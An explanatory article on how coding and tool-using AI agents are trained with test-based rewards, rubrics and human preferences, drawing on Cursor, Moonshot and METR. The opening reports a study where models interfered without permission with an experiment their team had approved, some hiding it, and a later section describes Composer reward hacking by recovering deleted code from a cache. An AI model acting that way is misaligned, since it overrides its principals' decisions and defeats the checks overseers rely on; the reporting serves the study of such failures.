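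Newer tests also show that a model can behave well in some scenarios and misbehave in others. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on Anthropic's original staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested it in a new scenario in which an agent has objected to an AI experiment that its team has approved. Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. The researchers searched for scenarios that would cause trouble, partly by testing these two models, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in normal use.

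*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that training a model cannot make its actions safe. Harmful text is harmful in itself, but the harm in an action depends on whether the user authorised it, which the model may not be able to tell. For example, a command to pay £400 for a hotel is fine if the user approved the booking but a serious mistake if they only asked about prices.

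This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but it goes too far, because the conversation often does contain the limits of the agent's authority, and training can affect whether the agent respects them. A judge can prefer the agent that asked before paying, but only if the judge sees the whole run rather than a single command. If the traveller's spending limit appears only in a company policy that the agent never receives, preference data won't help, and the payment system has to enforce the limit.

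## What is left for human preference when a program can check the result?

A program can check whether a booking agent bought a ticket for the right date and stayed within the traveller's budget, but it can't easily check whether the traveller would think the savings justified a 5 a.m. departure. Much of the training of coding and tool-using agents now relies on rewards that a program computes, which researchers call verifiable rewards. Developers add human preferences to cover what the program can't measure.

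### From tests to a reward

Many of these tasks take the same form as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the agent gets a project's code from before a fix and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. A program then runs tests that failed before the original fix, to check whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that already passed, to check whether it has broken anything else. For training, the reward can be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

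Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, turned many problems and code changes from GitHub into training tasks of this kind for its open model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the company's system could run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. If each attempt took an hour, the system would produce 240,000 scored runs a day. People would need 20,000 hours to compare those runs in pairs, at WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison.

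Tests also normally give the same patch the same score every time, whereas WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Using tests also avoids the need for a reward model, which can go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. But the agent learns little from tests on tasks that it always or never solves, because methods such as GRPO learn only from differences between attempts. Moonshot therefore measured how often its model could solve each maths and logic problem before reinforcement learning, and kept those of moderate difficulty.

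### What Cursor rewards besides correct code

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on a mixture of rewards. The research team started from Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble real sessions in Cursor's editor. The agent attempts each task several times, and software the team calls "verifiers" examines the resulting code, presumably by running tests where they exist.

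The table sorts the parts of the reward by how a developer could measure them.

| Part of the reward | Example | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the code does what the task requires | running tests |
| Effort | tokens, tool calls and turns used | counting |
| Tool habits | leaving items on a to-do list unfinished | fixed rules |
| Style and communication | readable code and clear messages | judgement |

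Cursor added some of the behaviour rewards after seeing what Composer 2 did in training. The agent would start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use the terminal and none of its other tools, neither of which makes a test fail.

A program can count tokens, but somebody has to decide what they should cost. Cursor's penalty for effort is:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

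Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 3 units of effort to 8 raises the penalty from 2 to 4, but going from 99 to 104 raises it only from 18 to 18.5. Cursor chose this shape because users notice each extra step more on a quick fix than on a job with hundreds of tool calls. This is also a human preference, although Cursor wrote it into a formula rather than learning it from comparisons.

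Mixing rewards also affects the choice of training algorithm. When every attempt at a task produces equally correct code, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify trivial differences in style, so Cursor's team left the division out.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The extra training on code may account for part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of each reward.

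### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often code that passes the tests is good enough for a project's maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

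The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

| Standard for acceptance | Average gap between test scores and maintainers' judgements |
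|---|---|
| Maintainer would merge it, adjusted | 24.2 points |
| Maintainer would merge it, unadjusted | 34.9 points |
| Maintainer thinks it is over 80% of the way to merging, unadjusted | 23.8 points |

Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, so better tests could catch some of these without any preference data. Test results and code quality also improved at different times. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, and the acceptance rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved code quality.

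METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and better prompting might resolve many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and the models are now at least a year old. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) among models that led the field when they came out.

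The 68% figure is a reason for caution about training on maintainers' decisions instead, because such a reward would have marked down about a third of the code these same projects had accepted.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) are written for one change and may be too strict for other solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of the 27 problems checked had a patch that failed the tests but was accepted by the maintainers. But people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and automatically collected training tasks may contain more of them.

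### Recovering the answer instead of writing it

Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor describes one way of making them:

1. An agent receives a working codebase with many tests. It deletes the code for certain features and leaves the rest working.
2. Composer receives the reduced codebase and has to write the missing feature again.
3. The tests for that feature provide the reward.

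In one task, Composer found a cache left by a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, which specifies the function's inputs and outputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor discovered both tricks using monitoring agents.

The tests could not detect this because they check only the finished code. A person comparing two finished patches would probably have missed it too, since the evidence is in the run.

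Whether this counts as cheating depends on what people want. A programmer who had deleted a file by accident might be delighted to get it back from a cache. Recovering the file was a failure here because Cursor wanted the agent to practise writing code, and the tests didn't check whether it had.

Search agents have a similar problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the common failure and says a developer has to verify both that the record of the run matches what the agent did and that the evidence it used is sound. An agent with an accurate record can still earn a reward for confidently retrieving an outdated fact. Neither check establishes that the task was sensible.

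### Written criteria

A research report or a travel plan has no tests to run. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good result contains, and have a language model score the agent's work against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall, and gives it a weight.

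Suppose a rubric for an itinerary has three criteria: arriving before the meeting (weight 5), explaining the drawbacks of the cheapest flight (weight 3), and being brief (weight 1). If the reward is the share of the total weight earned, a brief itinerary that gets the traveler there on time but skips the explanation scores 6/9, or about 0.67.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write research reports. Its judge scores one criterion at a time from 0 to 4, and the system divides the score by 4. For factual criteria, the judge also receives supporting evidence and an instruction not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics. The evidence lets the judge check claims it might otherwise have to guess about. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy learned to sound convincing.

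With rubrics, people express their preferences by choosing criteria and weights rather than by comparing results. A developer can read a rubric and see why a report lost points, which is much harder with a reward model's single number. But writing a rubric is difficult in the same way as writing the backflip reward by hand, where someone had to decide that height counted for 0.3. The judge can also misapply a good criterion.

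Human labels can help correct the judge's mistakes. People grade a sample of the agent's work, and the developer adjusts the judge until its grades are similar to theirs. *Reward Engine* (2026) borrows a related approach from software testing. It tries to find counterexamples where a reward fails before any agent uses that reward. After each repair, it reruns the accumulated cases to check that the fix hasn't brought back another error. It then freezes the reward during use.

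### How Kimi K2 combines tests and preferences

Moonshot's approach keeps the judge changing. The same model writes the responses and judges them, in what the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* calls a self-critique rubric reward:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains the model on public and in-house preference data so that it starts as a competent judge.
2. The model writes several responses to an open-ended request, such as a piece of creative writing.
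3. Acting as critic, the model compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. Meanwhile, the model also practises on tasks with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

In the last step, which is unusual, training can correct the critic if it prefers an elegant solution to a maths problem but the known answer shows that the solution is wrong. Moonshot hopes that regular practice on questions with known answers will also improve the critic's judgement on questions without them.

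This is plausible for reasoning and factual accuracy, but it is less obvious why checking mathematics would improve a critic's judgement of tone. Moonshot credits the loop with better creative writing and a better understanding of what users want, but the published scores are for the finished model and don't isolate the loop's effect. That model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts and ranked fifth in the votes on LMSYS's Chatbot Arena in July 2025, so the mixture at least allowed good results in both coding and human preference.

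Some of the rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and natural conversation, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two fixed rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid a response from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is a good response.

Moonshot admits that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. A booking agent trained this way might promise that a 40-minute connection is long enough. The fault would come from the criteria people chose, and more training on them would make it worse.

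Moonshot also mixes programs and judgement within single tasks. Code checks whether a response meets requirements such as a length limit, a language model judges whether it followed instructions that need interpretation, and a further check looks for false claims of compliance. For tool use, Moonshot generated simulated tasks, each with a rubric, and a judge kept only the runs that met the rubric. The model was then trained to imitate those runs, so rubrics influenced its tool use before reinforcement learning began.

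### Finishing layer or main ingredient?

On one view, checkable tasks now teach the agent to do the work, and preferences adjust how it communicates and how tidy the result is. Cursor trained Composer 2 along these lines, with intelligence as the main goal of reinforcement learning and the developer's experience as an additional one. LOOP's training, which used no preference data, raised its agent's score on AppWorld's normal tasks from 39% to 71%. Progress on checkable work has also been fast. METR tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and an update in November 2026 found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

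The opposing view is that most valuable work has no checker, so learned judgement will matter more as agents do more of that work. METR's update also supports this view. Newsroom America reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, real requests are vaguer than benchmark problems. The typical CursorBench task, which comes from Cursor's own engineers, has a 390-character description and needs 181 changed lines of code. Typical tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of it have descriptions of more than 1,000 characters and need 7 to 10 changed lines. A short request for a large change usually has many acceptable solutions, and tests written for one may reject the others.

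Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a kind of task without improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, partly because skills carry over from checkable ones. If so, developers may need less preference data than the opposing view suggests. But Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks, only more slowly. Training on those tasks requires some judgement of the results, so this part of the argument implies a larger role for learned judges.

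Describing human preference as a finishing layer fits the training of coding agents well, but it understates how much preference matters, because that layer determines whether maintainers accept half of the working patches. For a travel plan or a research proposal, a program can check only details such as dates and budgets, so most of the reward has to come from judgement.

METR's study can't show how much preference training would improve code, because it compared finished models whose developers may have used both kinds of reward. Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two copies of one model, one on tests alone and the other on tests and preferences, and having maintainers review the patches without knowing which model wrote each one.
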